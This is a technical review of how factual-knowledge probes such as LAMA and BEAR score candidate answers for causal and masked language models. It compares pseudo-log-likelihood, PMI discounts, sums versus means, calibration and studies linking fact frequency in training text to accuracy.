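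| Ombra mai fu is a form of opera. (0.49) | … aria. (0.45) |
| Ronaldo represents Portugal. (0.95) | … Brazil. (0.03) |
| Gary Trent Jr. was educated at the University of Washington. (0.79) | … the Duke University. (0.08) |
| iOS is developed by Google. (0.42) | … Apple Inc (0.34) |

The researchers found no systematic categories among the errors. Some looked like sensible guesses, such as assuming that Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist born in Turkey, also died there. Others looked random, such as placing a Welsh mountain in the highlands of France. Still others came from ambiguous names in the data. The Wikidata entry for "Ronaldo" is the Brazilian footballer, but the name alone fits Cristiano Ronaldo of Portugal just as well.

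The last two rows suggest a further problem with scoring whole sentences. Grammar and word choice affect the score, so a model could get both items wrong even if it has learned the facts. The template for education puts "the" before every institution, which suits "the University of Washington" but makes the true statement ungrammatical. Another published error on the same relation has the same form, with "the University of Oxford" ranked above "the Imperial College London". In the iOS example, the candidate is "Apple Inc", but most writers would just put "Apple". The usual name takes probability away from the official one, which is surface-form competition again.

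### Separating the data from the scoring

BERT-base scored about 31% on LAMA and 18% on BEAR. The two tests differ in their facts, candidate answers and scoring, and any of these differences could have contributed to the drop.

To compare the two datasets, Wiland and colleagues tested models on the relations that BEAR and T-REx share, using the same templates and statement scoring for both. BEAR's facts were harder. BERT-base, for instance, did very well on T-REx's questions about manufacturers and much worse on BEAR's, as one would expect after the removal of names like "Fiat Multipla". The differences between models were also smaller on BEAR, which the researchers think may be because T-REx gives models trained on Wikipedia a larger advantage. Because the scoring was the same for both datasets, the experiment tests only the effect of the data, not whether statement scoring is better than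 filling in a mask.

Ploner and colleagues supply a figure that helps with the scoring:

| Facts | Method | BERT-base (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-REx | Predicting a masked token | 31.3 |
| T-REx | Scoring statements | 40.5 |
| BEAR | Scoring statements | 18.4 |

On the same facts, the new method raised BERT's score by 9.2 points. The method also replaced a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens with a short list of plausible answers, so the gain can't all be due to scoring the full sentence. Switching to BEAR's facts then lowered the score by 22.1 points. The two sets don't cover the same relations, but lucky guessing doesn't explain the drop. Ploner and colleagues estimate that random answers to the T-REx questions would score about 90% below BERT's 40.5%. That is roughly 4%, close to the 4.7% that random answers score on BEAR.

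### Cost and limits

Scoring every candidate takes a lot of computation, because a single template produces roughly 200,000 statements, with about 23 candidates for most questions and 60 for the rest. On one consumer graphics card, BERT-base took about 16 minutes for BEAR and almost 4.5 hours for BEAR-big. BERT-base took four times as long as the similarly sized GPT-2 because the PLL requires extra passes. OPT-6.7B took about 14 hours for BEAR-big on a more powerful data-centre card.

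BEAR's questions are all in English, and its facts all come from Wikidata, mostly about people, places and works that many readers have looked up. It does not test general commonsense, such as how physical objects behave. BEAR leaves out relations with several right answers, which makes the scoring fairer but means it can't test whether a model knows all of Uganda's neighbours. Like any test with a list of candidates, it doesn't measure whether a model would produce the right answer on its own.

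The method also requires the model's probability for every token in a sentence that the tester supplies. These probabilities are easy to obtain when the model's weights are public, as they are for all the models in these studies. Companies that offer a model only through an online service often don't reveal them.

BEAR is public, so newer models may have trained on it. Kissling and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, since a knowledge probe is supposed to test facts that the model has read. This reasoning is fair for the facts but less convincing for the wording, because a model trained on BEAR's true statements could rank them first without being able to recall the same facts in other words.

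## Why the scoring rule changes the result

BERT-base did about nine points better on the T-REx facts with statement scoring than with mask prediction, though the list of possible answers also changed. Splitting a statement into parts shows what each scoring rule rewards and when two rules will give different answers.

### Causal models: the text before and after the answer

Let $u$ be the words before the answer, $a$ the answer, and $v$ the words after it. For a causal model, the chain rule gives

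$$\log p(u,a,v) = \log p(u) + \log p(a \mid u) + \log p(v \mid u,a)$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The answer-only score is the second term. The full-sentence score also includes the third, which measures how well the rest of the sentence follows from the answer.

In "The capital of Uganda is Kampala.", only the full stop comes after the answer, so the same candidate nearly always ranks first on both scores. The full stop can still change the result when candidates have similar scores. After "was educated at Duke", for example, a model may give "University" a much higher probability than a full stop, which lowers the score of the shortened name.

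The two scores can differ completely when the answer comes first, as in BEAR's template "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". The answer-only score is then the probability that a text begins with the country's name. Suppose a model gives "Peru" a probability of 0.004 as the first word and "Uganda" 0.001. By the answer-only score, it will choose Peru over Uganda for every capital, including Kampala.

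The full-sentence score also includes the capital's probability. Suppose Kampala has a probability of 0.3 after "Uganda has its governmental seat in" and 0.0001 after the same words about Peru. If the words in between are equally likely for both countries, we can ignore them and multiply each probability by that of the country's name, which gives 0.0003 for Uganda and 0.0000004 for Peru. The score therefore ranks answers by their probability given all the other words, as it does when the answer comes last, even though the model reads only from left to right.

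A few answer-first templates can greatly lower an answer-only average. With such a template, answer-only scoring selects the same candidate every time, which is correct 1.7% of the time if there are 60 equally common candidates. If a model would get 60% right with each of three templates by the full-sentence score, and one of them puts the answer first, its answer-only average is about 41%.

A tester can also drop the answer's own probability and score only the words after it. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, compared this partial score with the full one on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. One is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". They replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and compared the scores. "The suitcase" could get the higher full score simply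 because "trophy" was rare in the training text. The partial score compares only the probabilities of "is too big" after each noun.

One of their word-level models got 56.4% right with the partial score and 53.8% with the full one, and the partial score was more accurate for all ten models they compared on this test. On a smaller set of 60 pronoun questions, the full score was more accurate, at 60.0% to 53.3%, a difference of only four questions. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) repeated the Winograd comparison with newer models, using a mean over tokens for the full score. GPT-2 got 53% right with the full score and 59% with the partial one, while DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 for conversation, got 55% and 57%.

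### Masked models: what the other terms add

A pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) has one term for each token. If the answer is a single token, its term is the log-probability of that token in the blank, which is LAMA's score. Each of the other terms is the log-probability of a context token when that token is hidden and the answer is visible, so these terms measure how well the answer predicts its context.

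To see what these terms do, reduce the statement to a subject $s$ and an answer $a$, each one token long, and assume that all the model's predictions come from one consistent distribution. Then

$$\mathrm{PLL}(s,a) = \log p(a \mid s) + \log p(s \mid a) = 2\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a) + \log p(s)$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. Its last term is the same for every candidate, but its middle term varies. The more common an answer is in general, the more the PLL penalizes it.

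The discount can reverse a ranking. In the made-up example below, the subject has a probability of 0.01.

| Quantity | Common answer X | Rare answer Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer in general | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Probability of subject and answer together | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Answer given the subject | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Subject given the answer | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Product of the last two rows (PLL before taking logarithms) | 0.018 | 0.08 |

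With the subject visible, the answer-only score ranks X above Y, 0.6 to 0.2. A causal model's full-sentence score also ranks X above Y, 0.006 to 0.002. The PLL ranks Y above X, 0.08 to 0.018. All these numbers come from the same distribution, so even a perfect causal model and a perfect masked model that had both learned it could give different answers.

In this simple case, a causal model's full-sentence score and a masked model's answer-only score both rank candidates by their probability given the rest of the sentence, so the two scores are counterparts. BEAR instead compares the causal full-sentence score with the masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL).

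The PLL ranks Y above X only if X is more common than Y by a factor greater than the square of the ratio of their probabilities given the subject. In the example, X is three times as probable as Y given the subject, so it has to be more than nine times as common for the ranking to reverse, and it is 40 times as common. If X were 100 times as probable, it would have to be more than 10,000 times as common. The choice of rule therefore matters most for facts for which the model gives the competing answers similar probabilities.

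*MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), which ranks medical diagnoses, uses a family of scores that puts these rules on one scale. Leaving out its averaging over tokens, the score is

$$S_\alpha(a) = \log p(a \mid s) - \alpha \log p(a)$$

This is the answer-only score when $\alpha = 0$ and the PMI correction when $\alpha = 1$. Halving the PLL formula above gives $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so in the two-token case the PLL applies half the PMI correction. The paper uses $\alpha = 1$ and warns that a larger value can penalise common diagnoses that are correct.

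The size of the discount varies in real statements. The discount comes from predicting the subject from the answer, so it shrinks when the subject has several words that can be partly predicted from one another. In "San Francisco", for example, each word is easy to predict from the other, so the answer can add little. Within-word masking prevents this for the pieces of a single word, because their terms add up to the log-probability of the whole word given the rest of the sentence, but it doesn't prevent it between separate words. The formula also describes real masked models only roughly, because their predictions contradict one another.

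The same formula suggests that PLLs may give overconfident probabilities because they count the link between subject and answer twice. If two answers are equally common and the model favors one by 3 to 1, counting the link twice doubles the log-odds, which turns the odds into 9 to 1. Kissling and colleagues found masked models more overconfident than causal ones and attributed this to the lack of a well-defined sentence-level log-likelihood. Double counting would be a more specific cause.

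### Scoring the question instead of the answer

Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (*Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, 2020) measured the two parts of the PLL separately on four commonsense tests. They had RoBERTa-large score either the words of the answer with the question visible or the words of the question with the answer visible. They also scored the answers with the question removed, to see how often the model could pick the right one from the answers alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

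| Test | Chance | Answer, no question | Answer, given the question | Question, given the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | 50 | 54.6 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 22.0 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Swag | 25 | 60.6 | 72.5 | 48.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 37.1 |

On COPA and CommonsenseQA, an answer's plausibility by itself is nearly useless, and scoring the question works better. In Swag and HellaSwag, the task is to choose how a passage continues, and the wrong answers are machine-written, so the most natural-sounding answer is right at least half the time. Scoring only the question ignores that clue and lowers accuracy by more than 20 points.

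The formula would lead us to expect this, because discounting an answer's general probability helps when that probability is uninformative and hurts when it points to the right answer. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Tamborrino and colleagues divided the answer's score by its length but not the question's. They suggest that the question's words are also easier to compare because they are the same for every candidate, whereas the answers differ in length, word frequency and how strongly their words predict one another.

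Adding scores for windows of two, three and four neighbouring words hidden together raised accuracy further, to 80.0% on COPA and 56.1% on CommonsenseQA. One reason may be that a word is harder to guess when its neighbours are hidden too, so the model has to rely more on the answer.

### Whole statements or answers alone on BEAR

Wiland and colleagues tested whether BEAR needs to score the whole statement. For a masked model, scoring only the answer would save a pass through the network for every other token. Accuracy dropped significantly when they scored only the answer (paired t-test, $p = 1.1 \times 10^{-11}$). A p-value this small means that the drop was very consistent, but not necessarily large.

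The drop probably has different causes in the two kinds of model. A causal model's answer-only score ignores everything after the answer, so it amounts to guessing when the template puts the answer first. A masked model's answer-only score uses the text on both sides, so the order matters much less. The drop in its accuracy must come from leaving out the context terms, which lower the scores of common answers and may also add knowledge that the answer term lacks. For example, a real model can be better at predicting Uganda from Kampala than Kampala from Uganda, and the PLL uses both predictions.

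### Sums and means

Wiland and colleagues also compared the sum of a statement's token log-probabilities with their mean. The mean tended to give lower accuracy, and they recommend the sum for both kinds of model. To explain the lower accuracy, they use the example of "souvenir", whose last tokens are easy to predict and so raise the word's average.

Taking the mean over a whole statement causes a further problem. The words before the answer cancel out when sums are compared, but not when means are compared, because a longer answer spreads their penalty over more tokens. The table shows this effect using the four log-likelihoods from BEAR's illustration, "The capital of Uganda is ____". It counts each word and the full stop as one token, and the shares are the softmax of the scores.

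| Answer | Tokens in statement | Sum | Share | Mean | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kampala | 7 | −6.2 | 0.65 | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | 9 | −7.1 | 0.26 | −0.79 | 0.31 |
| Thimphu | 7 | −8.4 | 0.07 | −1.20 | 0.21 |
| Buenos Aires | 8 | −9.8 | 0.02 | −1.23 | 0.20 |

Kampala has the highest sum, but Bandar Seri Begawan has the highest mean. Suppose the country had a rarer name that lowered all four sums by 10. Kampala's lead in the sum would still be 0.9, but Bandar Seri Begawan's lead in the mean would grow from 0.10 to 0.41. So the mean favours long answers more strongly when the subject is obscure, whether or not those answers are right.

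Using a mean can also appear to improve calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Dividing by the number of tokens brings the scores closer together, so every answer gets a low share. If the model is usually wrong, those low shares are close to its actual accuracy.

Kissling and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the sum and the mean of the scores on BEAR, each taken over the whole statement and over the answer alone. They averaged the results separately for causal and masked models, and both means gave better calibration than the sums but significantly lower accuracy. With the whole-statement mean, the confidence of OPT-1.3B, a causal model, never rose above 0.5. For accurate models, the mean made calibration worse, because their confidence stayed low even when they were right.

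To choose between the four, they combined accuracy with the adaptive calibration error (ACE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across equally sized groups of answers:

$$H = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{ACC} \cdot (1-\mathrm{ACE})}{\mathrm{ACC} + (1-\mathrm{ACE})}$$

The whole-statement sum had the highest $H$ for both causal and masked models. However, $H$ depends mostly on accuracy when accuracy is low. With the sum, OPT-1.3B has an accuracy of 31.0% and an ACE of 0.207. A perfectly calibrated rule would get the same $H$ at an accuracy of 28.7%, only 2.3 points lower. For BERT-base, the difference is 2.4 points. Someone who cared mainly about calibration might choose a different rule.

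The sum may also not be the best rule for every factual test. Kissling and colleagues used it on FACTOR, which gives each passage one true and three false continuations. FACTOR's creators had used the mean. With the sum, Gemma 7B scored 16.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the smaller Gemma 2B scored 40.2%. Without comparable scores for the mean, we can't tell whether the sum caused this unexpected result.

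### Which PLL variant

Wiland and colleagues also checked, on factual questions, whether BEAR's within-word masking improves on the original PLL. In early experiments on LAMA, within-word masking had helped more than it did on BEAR, where the result depended on how they combined the tokens:

| Combination | Effect of within-word masking | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Slightly higher accuracy | 0.52 |
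| Mean | Much higher accuracy | 0.025 |

The original PLL gives the pieces of a split word log-probabilities close to zero, so the word lowers the total less than it should. Taking the mean inflates the score further, because the extra pieces also increase the divisor. That would explain why the correction mattered more with the mean than with the sum.

The p-value of 0.52 doesn't show that the variants are equivalent when scores are summed. The study had only six masked models, two of them multilingual models with low scores, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

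### Do balanced answers favour the PLL?

BEAR uses every answer to a relation equally often, which could favor rules that discount common answers. In the earlier example, X is three times as probable as Y given the subject, so X would be the better guess if the test questions followed the same frequencies as the text. In a balanced test, X and Y are correct equally often. If the subjects for each answer are otherwise typical, the best guess is then the answer that makes the subject most probable, which is Y (0.4, against 0.03 for X).

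The ideal $\alpha$ is 0 when the questions follow the text's frequencies and 1 when the answers are balanced. The PLL implies $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which on BEAR would bring masked models closer to the ideal than the full-sentence score brings causal ones. The Winograd results fit this reasoning. Most of that test's questions come in pairs, such as one with "big" and one with "small", and the right noun switches within each pair, so a noun's frequency doesn't help.

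Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, came closest to testing the explanation on factual questions. They replaced the subject with a mask token to see which answers the template alone made likely. For "[X] is affiliated with the ____ religion", BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% when choosing among religions. They then took the vector the network computes for the blank with the real subject, subtracted the one it computes with the subject masked, and used the difference to score the candidates. With this correction, BERT's answer for Albanians changed from "Christian" to "Muslim", the answer in LAMA.

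The last step, from vector to scores, is linear, so subtracting the vectors has nearly the same effect as subtracting the log-probabilities. The method is therefore close to PMI ($\alpha = 1$). Xu and colleagues tested it on LAMA, where some answers are much more common than others, and on the balanced WIKI-UNI. The table shows P@1 in percent with LAMA's handwritten templates.

| Model | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after | LAMA, before | LAMA, after |
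| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 20.0 | 24.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| BERT-large | 22.6 | 26.1 | 38.7 | 32.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 20.1 | 24.0 | 36.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5 | 31.9 | 51.9 | 48.4 |

The discount raised every model's score on balanced answers and lowered it on lopsided ones, for the causal Llama 2 as well as the masked models. The balance of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the kind of model.

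Xu and colleagues interpret the losses on LAMA as undeserved points being removed. To support this, they dropped the questions whose right answers were among those the template favours, and the correction then improved the LAMA scores too. That test is less convincing than it looks, because once those questions are gone, the favoured answers are always wrong, and any rule that penalises them will improve the scores.

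The gains of 3.5 to 4.4 points on WIKI-UNI are about as large as the biggest leads that masked models had over GPT-2 models of similar size on BEAR. The scoring rule could therefore explain some or all of those leads, and training on Wikipedia may also have contributed. However, the PLL applies only about half the discount, and WIKI-UNI tests different facts from BEAR.

On the continent questions that Ploner and colleagues examined, RoBERTa-base favoured Antarctica and the causal models favoured Europe. A discount on common names would explain this, but so would differences in training text, and the result covers only one relation.

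The other comes from the T-REx scores. If the PLL's only effect were to discount common answers, it should do worse than mask prediction on lopsided data. Xu and colleagues' BERT-base scored 37.1% when it filled in the mask from a list of suitable answers, while Ploner and colleagues' whole-statement scoring reached 40.5%. This suggests that the context terms add something useful besides the discount. But the two groups used different lists of candidates, which could also explain the 3.4-point gap.

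### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out how much the discount matters, researchers could score the same facts with both kinds of model and with several values of $\alpha$. Three comparisons would be the most informative:

- **Causal models with half the discount.** They would rank answers by the full-sentence score minus half of each answer's log-probability with a neutral subject. If this closes the gap with masked models on balanced answers, the PLL's discount is a likely cause of the gap.
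- **Masked models with the same discount but no context terms.** If the full PLL still does better than the answer-only score with $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the context terms must contribute something else, such as knowledge that the model can use only in the reverse direction.
- **Balanced and lopsided versions of the test.** The discount should help on the first and hurt on the second. A program needs to score the questions only once, because it can give questions with common answers more weight afterwards.

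The first round should use only answers that are a single token in every model, with separate results for templates that put the answer first and those that put it last. Otherwise, differences in answer length or word order could be mistaken for effects of the discount. Adding longer answers later would show how much they change the results.

Applying both rules to the same network would also help, since differences in training then couldn't affect the result. BERT is a poor choice. *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026) points out that BERT's left-to-right log-probability depends on predictions far outside its training. LLaDA-8B is more suitable. In the same study, a measure that uses left-to-right probabilities separated texts about causes from other texts as clearly with LLaDA as with causal language models.

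The models in *Dual-objective Language Models* are another option, because they can run in causal or masked mode. A tester could use the same model to compute the full-sentence score in causal mode and the PLL in masked mode. The model might recall facts differently in each mode, so the tester would still need the answer-only comparison in masked mode.

### What a study has to report

Readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret the difference between two models or compare it with results from another paper. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* tested an English and a Spanish model, each with about one billion parameters, on ARC-Easy in their own languages. The English model's score ranged from 61.2% with PMI to 71.6% with the plain sum. Its lead over the Spanish model ranged from 4.4 points with PMI to 8.0 with the mean per token.

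A study should give the formula for its score. It should say whether the score covers the whole statement, the answer or the text after it, and for a masked model, which tokens are hidden at each step. The term "length-normalised" is too vague because it can refer to different formulas. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes division by tokens and by bytes, and *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) treats an average probability and an average log-probability as separate rules. Naming a widely used tool isn't enough either. Gu and colleagues note that the Eleuther LM Evaluation Harness generally reports two accuracies for each multiple-choice task, one from the plain sum and one from the mean per character.

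A description in words can also be misleading. *Dual-objective Language Models* says that its PMI rule divides one log-likelihood by another, but its formula takes the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which means subtracting the log-likelihoods. The two rules can rank answers differently. Anyone using PMI also has to specify the neutral prompt, which may be empty, a start-of-text marker or a word such as "Answer:".

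The start-of-text marker matters for causal models even without PMI. Kauf and Ivanova had to add one before each sentence to get a probability for its first token. If a program leaves the first token out of the sum and that token is the whole answer, the score omits the answer's own probability and becomes the partial score that Trinh and Le used, with the full discount on common answers. For a similar reason, the description should include whether the statement ends in a full stop.

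Studies should describe their candidate answers in as much detail as their scoring formula. GPT-2 large scored 20.1% on BEAR's one-to-one relations with 60 candidates, and about 49% when Kissling and colleagues reduced the list to five. A study should report the number of candidates, how often each is the correct answer, and the scores for random guessing and for always choosing the most common answer. It should also publish its templates, show where the answer appears in each, and explain how it combines their results.

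Researchers should choose their main scoring rule before they see the scores. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, three rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time, so a researcher who chose afterwards could pick the rule that gave the preferred result. The paper keeps PMI as its main rule because it "was fixed in advance, never because it wins".

The most useful thing to publish is the log-probability of every token in every candidate statement. Readers can then calculate the sum, the mean and, for a causal model, the answer-only and partial scores without running the model again. A different masking rule or a PMI correction would still require new runs.

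## Statement scoring in studies of training data and confidence

Since 2025, researchers have used statement scoring to study how models learn facts from their training text and whether the scores show which answers to trust. Most models in these studies are small because the researchers had to train them from scratch to know what their training text contained.

### How often a fact appears

Christoph and colleagues trained eight causal models on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using four designs in two sizes each. Two of the designs, GPT-2 and Llama, are transformers, which can access every earlier token in the text. The other two, xLSTM and Mamba2, compress the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size.

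A program estimated how often each BEAR fact appeared by counting the sentences that name both the fact's subject and its object, including by alias. The count is only a rough guide because it misses facts spread over two sentences and includes sentences that name both but are about something else. For example, any sentence that mentions the Boeing 747 and Boeing counts as stating who makes the plane.

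The researchers scored BEAR in the usual way, by the summed log-probability of each whole statement. They then fitted a curve for the probability $F(x)$ that a model is right about a fact that appears $x$ times:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $L_0$ is the share of errors that no amount of text would remove, $x_0$ is the remaining error rate when the count is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how fast that error shrinks. All the models share $L_0$ and $x_0$, but each has its own $\alpha$. The researchers chose the values that made the models' actual right and wrong answers most probable, which gave $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$.

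The curve therefore predicts 12% accuracy on facts with no matching sentence, well above the 4.7% expected from guessing. Christoph and colleagues suggest that this is because the program missed some mentions and models can make educated guesses from related facts. Each time $1+x$ doubles, the error rate falls by the same proportion, about 6% for the smaller GPT-2 and 8% for the larger Llama.

The table shows the results. The last two columns give accuracy on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences and on the rest.

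| Design | Parameters (millions) | BEAR accuracy (%) | α | Under 1,024 | 1,024 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 209 | 28.0 | 0.084 | 26.2 | 83.4 |
| Llama | 208 | 31.0 | 0.103 | 29.1 | 88.7 |
| xLSTM | 247 | 28.1 | 0.086 | 26.4 | 79.4 |
| Mamba2 | 172 | 28.6 | 0.087 | 26.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-2 | 355 | 30.4 | 0.098 | 28.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama | 360 | 34.4 | 0.120 | 32.7 | 85.4 |
| xLSTM | 406 | 30.7 | 0.100 | 29.0 | 82.2 |
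| Mamba2 | 432 | 32.1 | 0.106 | 30.5 | 81.4 |

Llama did best at both sizes, and the small Llama beat the medium GPT-2 and xLSTM. According to the fitted curve, the medium Llama needs about 110 mentions of a fact to have an even chance of getting it right, while the small GPT-2 needs about 840. Larger models did better on the rarer facts, but size made no consistent difference on the most frequent ones. The most frequent facts make up only about 3% of BEAR, so differences of a few points on them may be due to chance. The researchers trained each model once and used the same training settings for all four designs, which may have suited some better than others.

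The curve fits the most frequent facts badly. At 1,000 mentions it predicts 51% accuracy for the smaller GPT-2, which actually got 83% of the facts in the top group right. The curve does not reach 83% until about 400 million mentions. Rare facts dominate the fit because there are so many more of them, so $\alpha$ is best read as a summary of how well a model learns rare facts. For the same reason, $L_0 = 0$ is weak evidence that BEAR contains few errors, although Christoph and colleagues take it as a sign of this. The curve still predicts about 17% error for the larger Llama at a million mentions, so many questions could be faulty even with $L_0 = 0$.

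They also tested each model at 42 points during training, grouping the facts by how often they had appeared in the training data so far. Accuracy within the lower-frequency groups levelled off fairly early. Much of the later improvement must therefore have come from facts moving into higher-frequency groups as training continued, rather than from the model learning more from the same number of mentions.

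### Removing the sentences that state a fact

Facts that appear often in the training data also tend to be about famous subjects, and models may do better on those for other reasons. A stronger test is to remove the relevant sentences, train a second model on what is left, and compare the two models.

*Under the Influence*, from November 2026, did this with models that use the GPT-2 medium architecture. One pair was trained on Wikipedia and the other on part of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text. The study considered only facts whose subject and object occur together at least ten times in the training text. That left 3,221 of BEAR's 7,731 facts for Wikipedia and 601 for Common Corpus.

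For each of these facts the first model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming just one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. They set this limit because deleting every mention of a country like France would have removed too much of the text.

The study again scored each statement by summing over the whole statement, and it counted a fact as correct only if the model was right with all three templates. The paper also reports length-normalised scores. The table gives accuracy in percent on the facts that had enough support in the text.

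| Training text | Score | Full text | Filtered text | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | Sum | 20.5 | 17.3 | −3.2 |
| Wikipedia | Length-normalised | 7.9 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Common Corpus | Sum | 18.8 | 15.1 | −3.7 |
| Common Corpus | Length-normalised | 7.4 | 8.9 | +1.5 |

With length-normalised scores, the Common Corpus model appears to do slightly better after the researchers remove the evidence. The difference is about nine facts and may be noise, but it shows that the choice of scoring rule can hide the effect a study is meant to detect.

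The drop of 3.2 points on Wikipedia is the net result of losses and gains. The first model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, but it still got about 400 right after their sentences had been removed. It also got about 160 facts right that the first model had got wrong. The paper attributes such gains to competition between answers. For example, if the filter removes most mentions of Warsaw, the model is less likely to answer Warsaw instead of Prague in the question about the Czech Republic.

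Chance is another possible reason. The study trained one model on each version of the text, and the order of the text differed between the two models. Under the strict three-template rule, a single changed answer turns a learned fact into an unlearned one. Without a second model trained on the full text, it is hard to say how many of the 261 losses and 160 gains would have happened anyway.

The 400 surviving facts are harder to explain by chance. The filter probably missed some names, since it could match only the aliases on its list. Models may also infer facts from text about other things. The study's main subject was influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a given output. Among the sentences that one such method rated most influential for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the fact's two entities and 19% named both. This is consistent with much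 of the evidence being indirect, but sentences naming one entity are also far more common than sentences naming both, and the study was testing whether these estimates can be trusted.

### From one language to another

Oji and colleagues used the same approach in September 2026 to test whether a model can use facts learned from English text when it processes Persian. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens, nearly all English, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. If the Persian training text never mentions a fact's subject, a correct answer in Persian should come from the English training text or from guessing.

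Their test has 500 facts in 20 relations, with five candidate answers each. For every candidate, they computed the length-normalised log-probability of the whole sentence and averaged it over five Persian templates written by a native speaker. The table gives accuracy in Persian with similar wrong answers ("hard") and with random ones. Guessing would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Text removed or replaced | Hard | Random |
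| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| All of it | – | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0 | 35.2 |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2 | 61.4 |

As the last row shows, removing a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm, so the drop to 32.4% came from losing the sentences about the subjects. Removing only the sentences that name both entities left much of the knowledge in place. Oji and colleagues think the model learned this remaining knowledge from neighbouring sentences, where an article names its subject once and gives the details later.

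The model scored 32.4% in Persian, only 6.4 points above the model that had read no Persian, so most of what it knew in English did not carry over. It got 39.9% of the facts it had right in English right in Persian too, compared with 24.4% of the others. The English-only model showed almost no such difference (27.5% and 24.1%), so the gap is evidence that some knowledge transferred, and not just that some questions were easier.

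Transfer depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at close to the rate of the English-only model, while facts about subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions transferred about 50% of the time. With hard candidates, facts about Iranian and other Persian-related subjects, which are much rarer in English, transferred 25.0% of the time, against 41.5% for other facts. With random candidates, where a Persian name can give the answer away, the Persian-related facts transferred more often than the others, at 55.2% against 48.7%. However, the 25.0% figure is based on only about 24 facts, because the model knew so few of the Persian-related facts in English.

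Replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones, which named the subject but gave no relevant facts, lowered accuracy when the model scored statements. But when the researchers used question-and-answer templates, the same replacement raised accuracy by 2.9 points on hard candidates and 5.7 on random ones. Because the result depended on the form of the test, it is risky to conclude that neutral mentions weaken a model's knowledge.

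### Training without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed far more. They wanted a model that relies on documents the user supplies instead of its own memory. A program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON74". It missed 10–13% of the names. For comparison, they also trained models of the same designs on the original text.

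Cohen and colleagues used LAMA to check that the models trained on anonymised text had not learned the facts. With no supporting passage, SmolLM-1.7B scored 34.7% after training on ordinary text and 3.9% after training on anonymised text. The corresponding scores for a three-billion-parameter Llama model were 40.3% and 3.8%. When given a passage containing the answer, SmolLM scored 48.5% after training on anonymised text and 43.2% after training on ordinary text, so its low score without a passage doesn't reflect a general failure to learn language.

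The paper describes answers generated by models that the researchers had trained further on each benchmark, and it gives no likelihood rule for LAMA, so these scores do not come from ranking statements. The scores are also not comparable with the P@1 scores of the original LAMA, which tested models without further training.

The method also replaces names in the test questions. A model cannot work out where "PERSON74" was born without a passage about that person, so it will score low whether or not it has learned the fact. A fair test of whether recall is suppressed has to keep the real names. One table lists a version without anonymised questions, with the same closed-book average over LAMA and SQuAD, 2.9%. But the paper discusses that version only for tests with supporting context, so it is unclear whether 2.9% is a new measurement.

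Other, more reassuring comparisons suggest that recall falls because the names are missing, not because the text is damaged in general. Replacing half of the names during training gave a closed-book average of 20.9%, and replacing three quarters gave 9.0%. Masking random tokens at a matching rate gave 28.7%, against 34.1% for ordinary training. Scoring complete statements with real names would be a simple way to confirm this explanation.

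### From scores to confidence

The studies of training data used only the top-ranked answer. Kissling and colleagues also used the distances between the answers' scores to test whether 21 causal and 8 masked models were more confident when they answered BEAR questions correctly.

The simplest measure of confidence is the largest share after a softmax over the summed statement scores. Another is the margin, the largest share minus the second largest. In BEAR's example about Uganda, where Kampala has a share of 0.65 and Bandar Seri Begawan 0.26, the margin is 0.39.

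The researchers measured calibration with the adaptive calibration error (ACE), using 20 groups of answers, and with the Brier score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

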